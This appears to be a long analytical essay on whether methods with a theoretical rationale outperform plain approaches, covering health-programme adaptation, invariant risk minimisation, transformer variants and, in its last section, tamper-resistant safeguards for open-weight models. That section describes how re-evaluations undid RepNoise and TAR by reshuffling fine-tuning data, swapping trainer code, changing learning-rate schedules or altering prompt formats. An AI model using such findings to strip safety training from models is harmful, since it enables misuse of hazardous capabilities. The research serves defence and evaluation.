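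In a larger analysis, *Adapted, Adopted, and Novel Interventions*, Olsson, von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues compared 523 Swedish studies and again found the largest effects for adapted programmes, followed by local ones and then unchanged imports. The order was the same in every setting except social services. This is better evidence than 11 studies, but it is not independent of the first analysis, which also covered Swedish research and involved three of the same researchers.

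Parenting programmes show no such ranking. Gardner, Leijten and colleagues, in *Transported versus homegrown parenting interventions for reducing disruptive child behavior*, combined 129 randomised trials and found that the effect sizes of imported and local programmes differed by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Their explanation is that parenting programmes built on the same principles have similar results wherever they come from. The Swedish result may differ because those studies ranged from addiction treatment to care of the elderly, where an imported and a local programme may have almost nothing in common. Testing the explanation properly would also require parenting programmes built on different principles.

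On this evidence, adapting a programme does not usually ruin it, and in some settings it may help. But the averages combine very different kinds of change. Changes that developers made for practical reasons, such as cutting sessions to save time, were associated with an average effect of 0.06 in the German-speaking countries and 0.73 in Sweden. The first average comes from five studies and the second from two, so neither is very reliable. It would be more useful to know which part of a programme somebody changed than whether they changed anything.

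### Functions and forms

The usual proposal for reconciling the two sides is to keep a programme's core functions, the parts that produce the effect according to its theory, and let their forms vary. It goes back to Hawe and colleagues, who wrote that "Fidelity resides in the theory of the change process" and not in any particular component. *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions* (2020) sets out a large American research funder's standards, which require investigators to describe both functions and forms. Its example is a diabetes programme whose core function is to make sure that patients and clinicians discuss blood sugar readings taken at home. A weekly phone call or an app might do this.

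Terrana, Viglione and colleagues (2024), in *The core functions and forms paradigm throughout EPIS*, applied the idea to a family weight-loss programme that a group of San Diego clinics already had for the Latino community. To protect children from adverse experiences, the team chose to add a parenting course and visits with a *promotora*, a community health worker who helps families find services and gives them emotional support.

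For the parenting course, the team chose Incredible Years, which had done well in many randomised trials. Its developers have strict rules about delivery, and it runs in groups over many long sessions. Families did not have the time and the clinics could not easily bill for it, so keeping the original form would have meant giving up the course. The team replaced the groups with individual sessions attached to the child's medical record. They took each session's purpose from the manual and looked for practical ways to achieve it. For example, one purpose was to help parents become social, emotional and academic coaches for their children. Staff could do this by explaining child development, solving problems with the parents, setting goals or acting out situations.

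With the *promotoras*, the team worked in the opposite direction because there was no detailed protocol to start from. The team began with one overall function, "being there for the family", and divided it into eight smaller ones. Five came from a model for helping people stop smoking, and the team added the other three, which appear in the table.

| Core function | Forms that could carry it out | How the team checks it |
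|---|---|---|
| Attune: build a supportive relationship and connect with what the family most needs | Ask open questions; listen actively; share a relevant personal experience; follow the family's priorities | *Promotora* and family each rate the relationship; *promotora* fills in a form after the visit |
| Actualize: look after oneself while dealing with other people's suffering | Write a reflection at the end of the day; attend supervision | End-of-day reflection form |
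| Asset identification: bring out the family's strengths and good experiences | Name strengths; ask about supportive relationships; ask about community activities | Form after the visit |

A *promotora* can attune to a family by listening well, even if she never mentions her own life. If she works through every item on the list but doesn't gain the family's trust, she has carried out the form without fulfilling its function. In the team's scheme, any one form may be enough but none is essential, while the functions together should be necessary and sufficient for the programme to work. The team made an exception for the *promotoras*, who only have to fulfil the overall function in every session and can use any mixture of the eight to do so.

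This makes the programme very flexible but fidelity hard to check. An observer can see whether a *promotora* asked an open question, but has to judge whether she was "there for the family", and it is hard to think of a well-meant visit that would clearly fail that test. The trial was still under way when Terrana and colleagues published their tables, so the links between functions and results were hypotheses.

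### Who decides what is core?

A team in San Diego chose a programme's core functions by formal consensus, in weekly meetings over four months. The team included researchers, a health coach from the clinics and an experienced trainer of *promotoras*. For *Using ethnographic methods to identify the core functions and forms*, Perez Jolles interviewed staff and patients at three Californian clinics, followed them at work and read documents. Both approaches are sensible ways to find out what people think a programme is for, but they can't show that a particular function causes the benefit.

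Trials seldom show which components matter either, because most of them test the whole package. If a programme with six components works, the trial gives no reason to credit one component over another. Terrana and colleagues add that which components matter may depend on the setting. For example, help with finding services might be the main benefit for a family that has none, but do nothing for a family that already knows where to go. The developers' list of core functions is therefore a hypothesis about the original population.

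Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues express this dependence as an equation:

value = intervention × context × implementation strategy

Context includes the patients, the staff, the organisation and the health system. An implementation strategy is anything people do to make the programme and its setting fit together, such as training staff or changing the programme. The equation means that a programme's effect can vary from place to place. It can't be used for calculations, because its terms have no units.

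Programmes built from the same specification can end up with different core functions. Villeval, Gaborit and colleagues (2019), in *Do the key functions of an intervention designed from the same specifications*, studied "Eat and Move Well!", an obesity-prevention programme for French preschool children. Three departments, the French equivalent of counties, had built it from one national specification. With help from local staff, the researchers listed nine or ten key functions for each department. Two departments had much in common, and seven of the functions in each were the same as or similar to one elsewhere. In the third, seven of the ten functions were unique or very different. Dieticians there worked only with the teachers, over two years, while dieticians in the other two taught the children directly for one year.

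One department's description rested on only two interviews, but that department was one of the two similar ones, so thin data probably do not explain why the third differed. The specification had left the functions implicit, and each department had filled them in. An evaluator who pooled the three departments would be averaging at least two different programmes that share a name.

Pérez and colleagues had a related difficulty in Cuba, where they studied a strategy for involving residents in the control of dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes, in 16 communities of about a thousand people each. The strategy's developers used the records to classify each part as carried out, left out, modified or added. The researchers learned much about what had changed, but could not tell which changes had helped and which had done harm.

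Pérez and colleagues discuss one proposal for identifying a programme's essential parts, which is to collect records of delivery and results from many studies of it and look for the parts whose absence goes with poor results. This requires several places to have left something out already, so some communities get a weaker programme before anyone learns why. Its proponents also advise keeping the whole protocol until somebody has identified the essential parts, a cautious approach that would have ruled out the San Diego course.

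The San Diego trial has four groups, which get the basic programme alone, with the parenting course, with *promotora* visits or with both. The trial can show whether each addition helps and whether they work better together, but not which of the eight *promotora* functions matter. Testing every combination of those functions would take 2⁸ = 256 groups. Some designs need far fewer, but they would still require training some *promotoras* to be helpful without attuning to the family.

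Researchers therefore can't fully identify the core of most programmes before they spread, but they can still predict some failures. Anyone who had written down that Strengthening Families works by changing how parents and children deal with each other could have objected when the parents dropped out of the Swedish version. But the published explanation came after the failure, and researchers can always find an explanation of that kind because every new version differs from the original in some way. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018), writing about failed replications of family and drug-prevention programmes, list procedural changes, evaluation errors and small samples among the possible causes. Each of these can make a good programme look bad, but researchers can also keep using them to excuse a bad programme unless they name the core functions and measure delivery before the results arrive.

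### Do programmes based on theory work better?

If theory identifies what makes people change, programmes that use it should have larger effects. *Using the Internet to Promote Health Behavior Change* (Webb, Joseph and colleagues, 2010) gave the best-known evidence that they do. It covered 85 randomised studies of internet programmes on exercise, diet, drinking, smoking and similar behaviours, with 43,236 participants. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.23. If results follow a bell curve, about 56% of people in a programme with that effect do better than the average person without it.

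Webb and colleagues then scored how far each programme used theory by adding up eleven yes-or-no items, such as whether the report mentioned a theory, whether the developers had used it to choose their techniques, and whether they had linked each technique to something in the theory. Programmes with higher scores had larger effects (β = 0.22, P = .049). The number of techniques a programme used, such as setting goals or planning for relapses, was a stronger predictor of effect size (β = 0.36, P < .001).

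Webb and colleagues tested these predictors separately, so the square of each β is the share of the variation in effects associated with that predictor, about 5% for theory and 13% for the number of techniques. Developers who work through a theory may well include more techniques, so part of the 5% could come from the techniques rather than the theory.

The detailed results are also mixed. Nine programmes used the theory of planned behaviour, in which people act on intentions that depend on their attitudes, on what others approve of and on how much control they think they have. These averaged 0.36, compared with 0.15 for twelve programmes using social cognitive theory, which emphasises how people, their behaviour and their surroundings affect one another. The choice of theory may therefore matter more than having one, though the intervals overlap. Using theory carefully did not seem to produce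 the best results. The ten programmes whose developers had linked every element of the theory to a technique averaged 0.18, with an interval that included zero. Only two programmes had linked every technique to theory, too few to average.

A review of 34 HIV prevention programmes for young people in sub-Saharan Africa found no benefit from theory (Michielsen, Chersich and colleagues, 2012, *Nothing as Practical as a Good Theory?*). Twenty-five of the programmes cited at least one theory and nine cited none. Results varied widely in both groups, and the reviewers found no pattern that separated them. They did not calculate an average effect for either group. With only nine programmes in one group, the review could have missed a modest benefit.

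Prestwich and colleagues (2014) also looked at how programmes used theory, not just whether they mentioned it. Cummins (2022), in *Explanations for the Cloudy Evidence That Theory Benefits Health Promotion*, describes the effects they found as "weak at best". Hagger defends theory in a published debate, *Do interventions based on behavioral theory work in the real world?* (Hagger and Weed, 2019), but cites the Prestwich meta-analysis as evidence that a stated theoretical basis made no difference. Later work on physical activity has not settled the matter. Cummins mentions one meta-analysis that found larger and more consistent effects with theory, but also another meta-analysis and a review of earlier reviews that found no advantage.

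Weed, Hagger's opponent, doubts that we can learn much about ordinary life from the trials. In England about 20% of people take up sport or do more of it in a given year and about 20% give up or do less, while the national total hardly changes. A scheme that attracts people who were about to start anyway will seem to have changed them. One set of English pilots was said to have made more than 30,000 people active, although most of them had been "ready to change" when they joined. A randomised control group solves this problem, but schemes outside research often have none. Hagger blames the lack of change across whole populations on short-lived funding and poor delivery (implementation failure), while Weed blames the interventions themselves (intervention failure). We can't tell from national statistics who is right, because they don't include what each programme delivered.

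### Why the record is mixed

Many programmes cite a theory without using it. Cummins notes that some researchers admit they added theory superficially to please reviewers. Of the 25 HIV programmes with a theory, only three gave a reason for choosing it, and four used it only to design the evaluation. Prestwich and colleagues found that just 9% of studies used all the elements of a theory. Hagger calls programmes "theory-inspired" when they name a theory but do not properly connect it to what they do.

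Programmes that cite no theory often draw on one anyway. In a review of printed health materials, 60% of the studies that cited no theory still used a concept from one. Nearly all the African HIV programmes were based on the assumption that knowledge, attitudes or role models determine sexual behaviour, whether or not they named a theory behind it. Programmes that cite a theory can therefore be very similar to those that don't, so we shouldn't expect a comparison between them to show much difference.

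The clearest exception among the HIV programmes tried to keep girls in school. It had no explicit basis in behavioural theory, but the girls in it had fewer new HIV and herpes infections than the control group. Michielsen and colleagues advise caution because the figures did not account for how many girls were infected at the start. The case is still useful because the programme had a rationale, that staying in school would indirectly reduce the girls' risk, even though reviewers looking for named theories would classify it as having no theory.

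Studies that use theory also tend to differ from others in other ways. In one group of cancer-screening studies, all those that cited no theory had the lowest scores for study quality, although other reviews have found no strong link between the two. A team that knows the theory may also have more money or take more care, which would make theory look more useful than it is. But weak studies can exaggerate benefits, so if the studies without theory are weaker, theory could look less useful than it is. Cummins mainly recommends testing theory within a study. In practice, this would mean giving two teams the same budget, contact time and number of techniques, and letting only one of them use the theory.

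That experiment is hard to do because researchers revise theories to include whatever works. For example, after self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do something, proved important, researchers added it to the established health belief model. A designer who reads only the evidence will now choose many of the same targets as one who starts from the theory.

The most serious gap is that many trials never measure the mechanism. Suppose a theory predicts that a course will increase teenagers' confidence in asking for a condom, and that more confident teenagers will use condoms more often. If condom use stays the same, a trial that measured only condom use gives little indication why. If confidence did not rise, the course was a poor way to raise it or staff delivered it badly, and the theory may still be right. If confidence rose and condom use stayed the same, the result counts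 against the theory. If condom use rose without any change in confidence, the programme succeeded, but the result still counts somewhat against the theory.

Michielsen and colleagues think HIV programmes often fail because people's intentions don't lead to changes in behaviour. The usual theories treat sex as one person's decision, but a girl with an older partner who gives her money may have firm intentions and little power to act on them. If this explanation is right, following those theories more faithfully would not have helped.

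Cummins also explains the results by noting that the reviews count every theory equally, so an untested idea or a theory meant for some other behaviour goes into the same average as a well-supported one. This is a fair complaint, but it could be used to explain away any disappointing result, since a reviewer can always decide afterwards that the theories were bad. Cummins proposes recording how well established each theory is and whether it applies to the behaviour being studied. This would work only if reviewers made those judgements before looking at the effects.

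### What carries over to model training

A simple comparison of AI safety methods with and without a rationale would repeat the health reviews' mistakes, because a paper can cite a rationale that had no part in designing the method, and a team with a rationale may also spend more effort on tuning. A safeguard can also fail in a new codebase because of a bug, and, as with health programmes, poor implementation can become an excuse for a method's failure. Developers should therefore state the method's core function in advance and check that the claimed internal change took place.

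Unlike health programmes, AI safety methods can be tested repeatedly under nearly the same conditions. A town that has been through a health programme cannot go back and try another version, and no second town is quite like it. A developer can train copies of one starting model with and without a method, using the same data and changing one detail at a time. Chang and colleagues' reruns show that even an identical design can give a different model, but a team with enough computing power can repeat the design until the average is clear. Software also doesn't skip steps, as programme staff sometimes do. Developers can therefore remove a method's supposed core function and see whether the effect disappears, without depriving any family of help.

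## Methods derived from theory against plain training under equal tuning

Image classification is a convenient setting for comparing methods derived from theory with plain training. In domain generalisation, a developer trains a model on data from several sources, such as scans from three hospitals, and tests it on a source the model has never seen. Plain training, known as empirical risk minimisation, pools the data and minimises the average loss. It includes no argument for why the model should work on a new source. The competing methods use loss functions derived from an argument about what stays the same between sources. Researchers can run every method on the same network and images, and give each the same amount of tuning.

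### The argument behind invariant risk minimisation

The best-known derived method is invariant risk minimisation, or IRM. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains it with cows and camels. In a typical photo collection, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts, so a network can score well by treating green as a sign of a cow, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Training on a single pooled collection does not favour the animal's shape over the background. Suppose, though, that 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows then varies between countries, while the link between shape and cows stays the same. Researchers usually lose this information by shuffling all their data together.

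IRM turns the argument into an objective with two levels. Write Φ for the part of the network that turns an image into a representation, w for the classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e (one country's photos, say). The ideal version is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment separately.

A representation that includes the background fails this condition, because the best use of the background differs between countries.

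The ideal version is very hard to solve, since every training step contains a further training problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative measures whether scaling the model's outputs up or down slightly would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the outputs are not optimal there. The hyperparameter λ sets the derivative's weight in the training objective.

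Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

We can work through the penalty with two simple rules, one that outputs 0.7 times the colour and one that outputs 0.5 times the shape. The label and both cues are each +1 or −1, and the loss is ½(output − label)².

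| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, first training environment | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| Loss, second training environment | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Derivative, first training environment | −0.07 | 0 |
| Derivative, second training environment | +0.07 | 0 |
| Loss, test environment | 1.305 | 0.375 |

Plain training selects the colour rule because its training losses add up to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule. But the colour rule is too cautious in the first environment and too confident in the second, so its penalty is 2 × 0.07² = 0.0098. When the penalty weight λ is above about 25, the shape rule has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty. In the test environment, the colour rule is wrong nine times in ten.

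The networks behaved much like the rules. Over ten runs, accuracy in the test environment averaged 17.1% with plain training and 66.9% with IRM. A perfect model that used only shape would get 75%.

### Nine methods with the same tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with IRM and seven other specialised methods on seven image datasets. Both had helped to invent IRM, so they were unlikely to be biased against it. They tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and each held-out domain. They then repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, because chance can affect a method's results through the hyperparameters sampled as well as through the seed. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

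Plain training correctly classified 67.0% of images from unseen domains, and the eight alternatives scored between 65.5% and 67.2%. IRM scored 66.0%. Most of its gap with plain training came from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and plain training scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, the two methods' averages were within 0.2 points of each other.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the models behind these figures by their accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. They also tried choosing models by leaving out each training domain in turn and scoring the model on the domain left out, and by using images from the test domain, which a developer would not have in practice. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

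| Images used to choose the model | Plain training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A left-out training domain | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM has no advantage over plain training when settings are chosen using held-out images from the training environments, but it leads by almost 12 points when they are chosen using images from the test domain. Colour is an excellent cue in the training environments, so choosing on held-out images from them favours settings under which the penalty has little effect. Holding out a whole training domain is not much better, since only one environment is left to train on and the invariance penalty has nothing to compare. Images from the test domain can be used to identify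 which settings made the model ignore colour. But IRM's overall lead with test-domain selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets it trails by almost 2 points on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a way to choose its hyperparameters is incomplete. IRM's rationale has a serious gap here, because the causal argument explains why a penalty should help but not how large it should be. The obvious way to choose its size selects for the behaviour that the penalty is supposed to remove.

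### Did the tuning, the penalty or the theory fail?

Unequal tuning can make a method look better than an equally good baseline. Suppose each one's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try 50 settings of their own method and one arbitrary setting of the baseline, the best of the 50 will beat the baseline by about 4.5 points on average.

The original IRM experiment had this flaw. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), Arjovsky and colleagues chose plain training's settings arbitrarily but chose IRM's partly by accuracy in the test environment. *Fishr* (2021), which presents a related method, lists the IRM settings found by that 50-trial search, including a penalty weight of 91257.18613115903.

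To equalize tuning, Kamath and colleagues drew settings for IRM and plain training from the same random distribution and ran each method 100 times. IRM still did clearly better on the original Colored MNIST problem, so its gain there did not come from unequal tuning. But the IRM model that did best on its own training objective did worse in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero, so a developer without test data could easily have missed the good settings.

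Weak baselines explain more of the reported gains on real photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of plain training beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points, although many earlier papers had presented specialised methods as improvements. They credit a larger network and more varied training images as well as careful tuning, so tuning alone doesn't explain the result. They accept that another method might overtake plain training with the same improvements.

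The penalty is a separate problem because it doesn't fully implement the theory. The ideal version requires that no other classifier does better on the representation. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output helps, and some models that rely on colour pass this check in every environment. Kamath and colleagues found a simple case with the same two cues. Shape now agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They calculated the losses exactly, as if each method had unlimited data.

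| How often colour agrees with the label | Plain training | Ideal IRM | Practical penalty at unlimited weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

In this version of the problem, the practical penalty makes the model rely on colour more than plain training does, and adding more environments of the same kind doesn't fix this. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on it, IRMv1 and plain training did about equally badly. This failure was milder than the calculation predicts, but IRMv1 no longer had an advantage over plain training.

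Kamath and colleagues also calculated the effect of shifting the cue frequencies by half a percentage point or less, as sampling error in a finite dataset might. No useful model then satisfied the strict condition exactly, so the strict version produced a model that always outputs zero.

The theory's assumptions may also fail. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear version of IRM finds the stable cues if the training environments are varied enough, but the number of environments required grows with the number of input dimensions. With 100 input dimensions and a representation that keeps 10 of them, the theorem requires more than 100 environments, while Colored MNIST has two. Arjovsky and colleagues could not extend the proof to neural networks.

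In most of the photo datasets, the relation that IRM is meant to protect probably doesn't change between environments, because people in different places tend to give the same picture the same label. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that plain training should do well in such cases. Kamath and colleagues also cite an argument that IRM can beat plain training only if the environments contain many of the same kinds of input. In one benchmark, PACS, a model must recognise objects in styles it wasn't trained on, such as cartoons, so the environments may share few kinds of input. Someone reasoning from IRM's rationale could therefore have predicted much of the disappointing result on photographs.

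Making a model treat all domains alike can do harm. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) split a model's error on new domains by whether the model had failed to fit the training data, failed to separate the classes in the new domain, or separated them in a way its classifier could not use. On a version of Colored MNIST, most methods made the training domains indistinguishable inside the model, but new domains still looked different. On tissue images from five hospitals, as the hospitals became harder to tell apart, tumour and healthy tissue also became harder to separate in an unseen hospital.

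On the hospital images, plain training's error in the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7% when a network pretrained on a large general image collection was frozen and only the final classifier was trained. IRM on the same frozen network had an error of 8.1%. The frozen network also had a different design, so freezing may not explain all of the improvement, but the choice of network mattered far more than the choice between IRM and plain training.

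All three explanations have some support, but each applies to different cases. Weak baselines and unsuitable assumptions probably account for most of the missing gains on photographs. The faulty penalty matters when a misleading cue exists but is weaker than the true one. The method works on the original Colored MNIST problem, but only with the right settings.

### Where invariance methods win

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) defend the approach in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* with tests of seven versions of IRM, each run ten times. The results below show accuracy in per cent, averaged over several test environments, for plain training and IRMv1 on six of their datasets.

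| Dataset | Misleading cue | Plain training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 49.2 | 68.3 |
| Colored Object | Colour | 41.1 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | A digit added to the picture | 40.4 | 61.5 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | Hair colour | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| VLCS | Surroundings | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| PACS | Texture | 70.0 | 68.9 |

In the first three datasets, researchers built in a cue that is strong in training and unreliable afterwards. IRM gains about 20 points on each, and so do the other six versions. On Colored MNIST, accuracy differs between the best and worst test environments by 91 points for plain training and 2 points for IRMv1. In the other three datasets, the cue does less harm and IRMv1 gains nothing. This pattern matches what the causal argument predicts and is the best evidence that the rationale has some value. Developers can use it to judge when to expect a benefit,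 but an average over seven datasets hides it.

The rationale is much less useful for choosing between versions of the method, because much of the apparent advantage of one derivation over another on Colored MNIST came from an implementation detail, the number of images used in each training step. IRM researchers had usually used the entire training set in every step, and the seven versions then scored between 65.4% and 67.9%. When Zhang and colleagues used about 1,000 images per step, all seven improved, the range narrowed to between 67.7% and 68.8%, and the version that had come last matched IRMv1.

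The ranking of versions also depended on the test environment. IRM-Game beat IRMv1 in the usual environment but lost to it in those where colour was less misleading. Nearly every version got worse when Zhang and colleagues widened the network beyond 390 units, the width selected in the original random search.

In their own comparison, Zhang and colleagues' new version beat plain training on the last three datasets by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 points. Given the earlier history, a gain of half a point should be tested by another group, with both methods tuned equally.

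*Moment Alignment* (2025) calls plain training the standard baseline for domain generalisation, and *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) still compares its new method with both plain training and IRM. Researchers are also starting to apply invariance methods to language models. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, use one when a model learns to reason from another model, and say that earlier invariance methods were mainly for classifying images or tables. The evidence from image classifiers is therefore only a limited guide to text generation, where most safety training now takes place.

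### Fifty-one changes to the transformer

A second historical test comes from Narang and colleagues, who retested published changes to the transformer in a new codebase. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* reports results for 51 variants of a model with 223 million parameters. Most of the useful variants were small changes, designs that came from the codebase used for the retest, or changes that made the model larger or slower.

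Narang and colleagues did not rate the rationales, but a few of their cases suggest that having a rationale was a poor predictor of whether a method survived. In this table, lower loss and higher summarisation scores are better.

| Variant | Reason for the design | Pretraining loss | Summarisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | | 1.838 | 17.78 |
| SwiGLU | None offered | 1.789 | 18.20 |
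| Mixture of softmaxes | Lets the output step express more | 1.821 | 17.62 |
| Transparent attention | Helps training signals pass through the layers | 1.874 | 10.40 |
| Evolved Transformer | Automated search | 1.863 | 10.76 |

SwiGLU is an activation function, the simple formula applied to each unit's output. Noam Shazeer proposed it in 2020 but didn't explain why it works, crediting "divine benevolence". It held up well enough that Zhao and colleagues used it in their baseline. Transparent attention had a sensible rationale and worked for translation, but its performance collapsed on summarisation. The mixture of softmaxes also had a sensible rationale and lowered the loss, but it made training more than a third slower. Shazeer helped to run the retest, which may have favoured SwiGLU, and these cases are too few to settle the question.

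Narang and colleagues checked whether mistakes in their own implementations explained the failures. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new code was correct.

Tuning is harder to rule out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method its own hyperparameter search, but Narang and colleagues kept nearly all settings fixed, arguing that a truly useful change should not need special ones. This is a stricter test of survival, though it may favour the original transformer, since its developers had chosen the settings to suit it. To check this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one failed variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the better one lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the original transformer's 2.182 at the same stage. Lack of tuning had made this variant's result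 worse, but it wasn't the main reason the variant failed.

Zhao and colleagues' newer retest also used fixed settings. Nine changes that they trained successfully at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters either helped at both sizes or hurt at both, but the ranking of the helpful ones changed, and the best at the smaller size came sixth at the larger. They also sorted changes to attention by whether they kept softmax, the step that makes the attention weights sum to one, but this didn't predict which would work. The largest failure replaced softmax, but the best result at the smaller size came from a change whose weights also didn't sum to one. After seeing that result, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the change worked because it still let the model concentrate its attention on a few words.

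One of the failures Zhao and colleagues reported may be weak evidence against the original idea. HyperConnections gives a model several parallel channels between layers, and its inventors reported benefits in a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues' codebase could not mix the channels on the way into each layer, so they built a version that worked only on the output. It did worse than the baseline at the smaller size and broke down during training at the larger one. If mixing at the input is part of the core function, they tested a different method under the same name. The Swedish version of Strengthening Families similarly kept its name after parents had stopped taking part.

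## Safeguards meant to resist retraining of open-weight models

People may deliberately try to remove a safeguard from an open-weight model, whereas nobody was trying to make the image classifiers or the transformer variants fail. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain the model, and the developer can't take the copies back. Ordinary refusal training gives little protection, because a few steps of fine-tuning can remove it. Several groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. The rationales for these safeguards are unusually explicit, but the person trying to remove one chooses the seed, the data order and every other detail of the retraining.

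### Two rationales

RepNoise rests on evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities inside the model and only routes around them, so an attacker has very little to teach. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that relearning would be much harder if the model's activations (its internal responses to a text) carried no information about harmful text. They derive this from an approximate theory of how likely training is to get from one set of weights to another. In simplified form, RepNoise minimises

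L(harmless) + α · D(harmful activations, noise) − β · L(harmful).

L is the loss on a given kind of text, and D is the distance at each layer from the model's activations on harmful text to random noise. The first term keeps the model useful, the second pushes its representations of harmful text toward noise, and the third makes it worse at producing harmful answers. The hyperparameters α and β set the balance between the terms.

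Rosati and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, using six combinations of learning rate and amount of harmful data. Without a defence, its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. When they left out the noise term, which the rationale emphasises, the score reached 0.77 in the strongest attacks, so the term did contribute to the defence.

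They also checked whether RepNoise changed the inside of the model as claimed. RepNoise gave no protection when they kept the first ten layers fixed while applying it, but fixing layers 20 to 31 made hardly any difference. After RepNoise, a simple classifier using the model's activations was also worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. Most safety methods get less checking than this. But such a classifier detects only information in an easily readable form, so its lower accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone.

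Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains the model against simulated attackers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scramble the model's representations of hazardous text, much as RepNoise does. They then repeat three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how uncertain the attacked copy is when it predicts hazardous text.
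3. Adjust the original model so that the attacked copy would be more uncertain, while preserving the original's performance on harmless text.

If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the objective is roughly

minimise λ₁ · average of R(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L(θ, harmless),

where R is low when the attacked copy is very uncertain. Working out exactly how a change in θ would affect the weights after 64 further steps takes too much computing. TAR therefore finds the adjustment that would improve the attacked copy and applies it to the original, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to the weights. As with invariant risk minimisation, developers train on an approximation of the argument.

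Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on expert biology, used as a stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and the unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.5%. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, and the average after 26 different attacks was only 35.2%. With the best of the other defences they compared, the average was 61.3%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, which is a large loss for a general-purpose model.

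Some of the experiments with TAR support its rationale. Without the simulated attacks, accuracy after real attacks averaged 61.6%, so scrambling alone was not enough. Longer simulated attacks also gave longer-lasting resistance, as we would expect if the simulation produces the resistance. However, one kind of attack brought accuracy back to 58.7% in an earlier version of TAR, and adding that attack to the simulations cut the figure to 29.7%. TAR may therefore protect mainly against attacks that resemble those its developers thought of.

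### Changing the attacker's details

In a 2025 conference paper, Qi and colleagues re-evaluated the released RepNoise and TAR models, changing details of the attack or the test. They mostly used kinds of attack that the original papers claimed the models could resist.

RepNoise's original tests used a single data order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. They also replaced the original training software with a widely used trainer.

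| What changed | Safeguard | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data order | RepNoise | Harmfulness of 0.10 to 0.13 at the two higher learning rates | Worst of five runs about as harmful as the undefended model |
| Data order | TAR | Two attacks failed and a third reached about 45% accuracy | Best of five runs above 60% for all three attacks |
| Trainer code | RepNoise | As above | Attacks more consistent, with results like the undefended model's |
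| Learning-rate schedule | TAR | Attack erratic, sometimes failing | Attack recovered most of the accuracy every time |
| Prompt format, without retraining | TAR, first release | About 25% accuracy | Above 45% accuracy |

The published results all lay within the range of the five repeats, and the RepNoise figures matched the original ones when shuffling was turned off. So the original reports were accurate about the runs they described, but those runs used only one or a few data orders, too few to represent all the orders an attacker could use.

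The prompt-format result has a different cause. Tamirisa and colleagues traced it to their training data. The text meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a lot of the material they wanted the model to forget. When they cleaned the data and retrained, the weakness went away. However, Qi and colleagues found that the corrected model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. The original evaluation had measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, which hid much of this damage.

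### The sampler that ignored the seed

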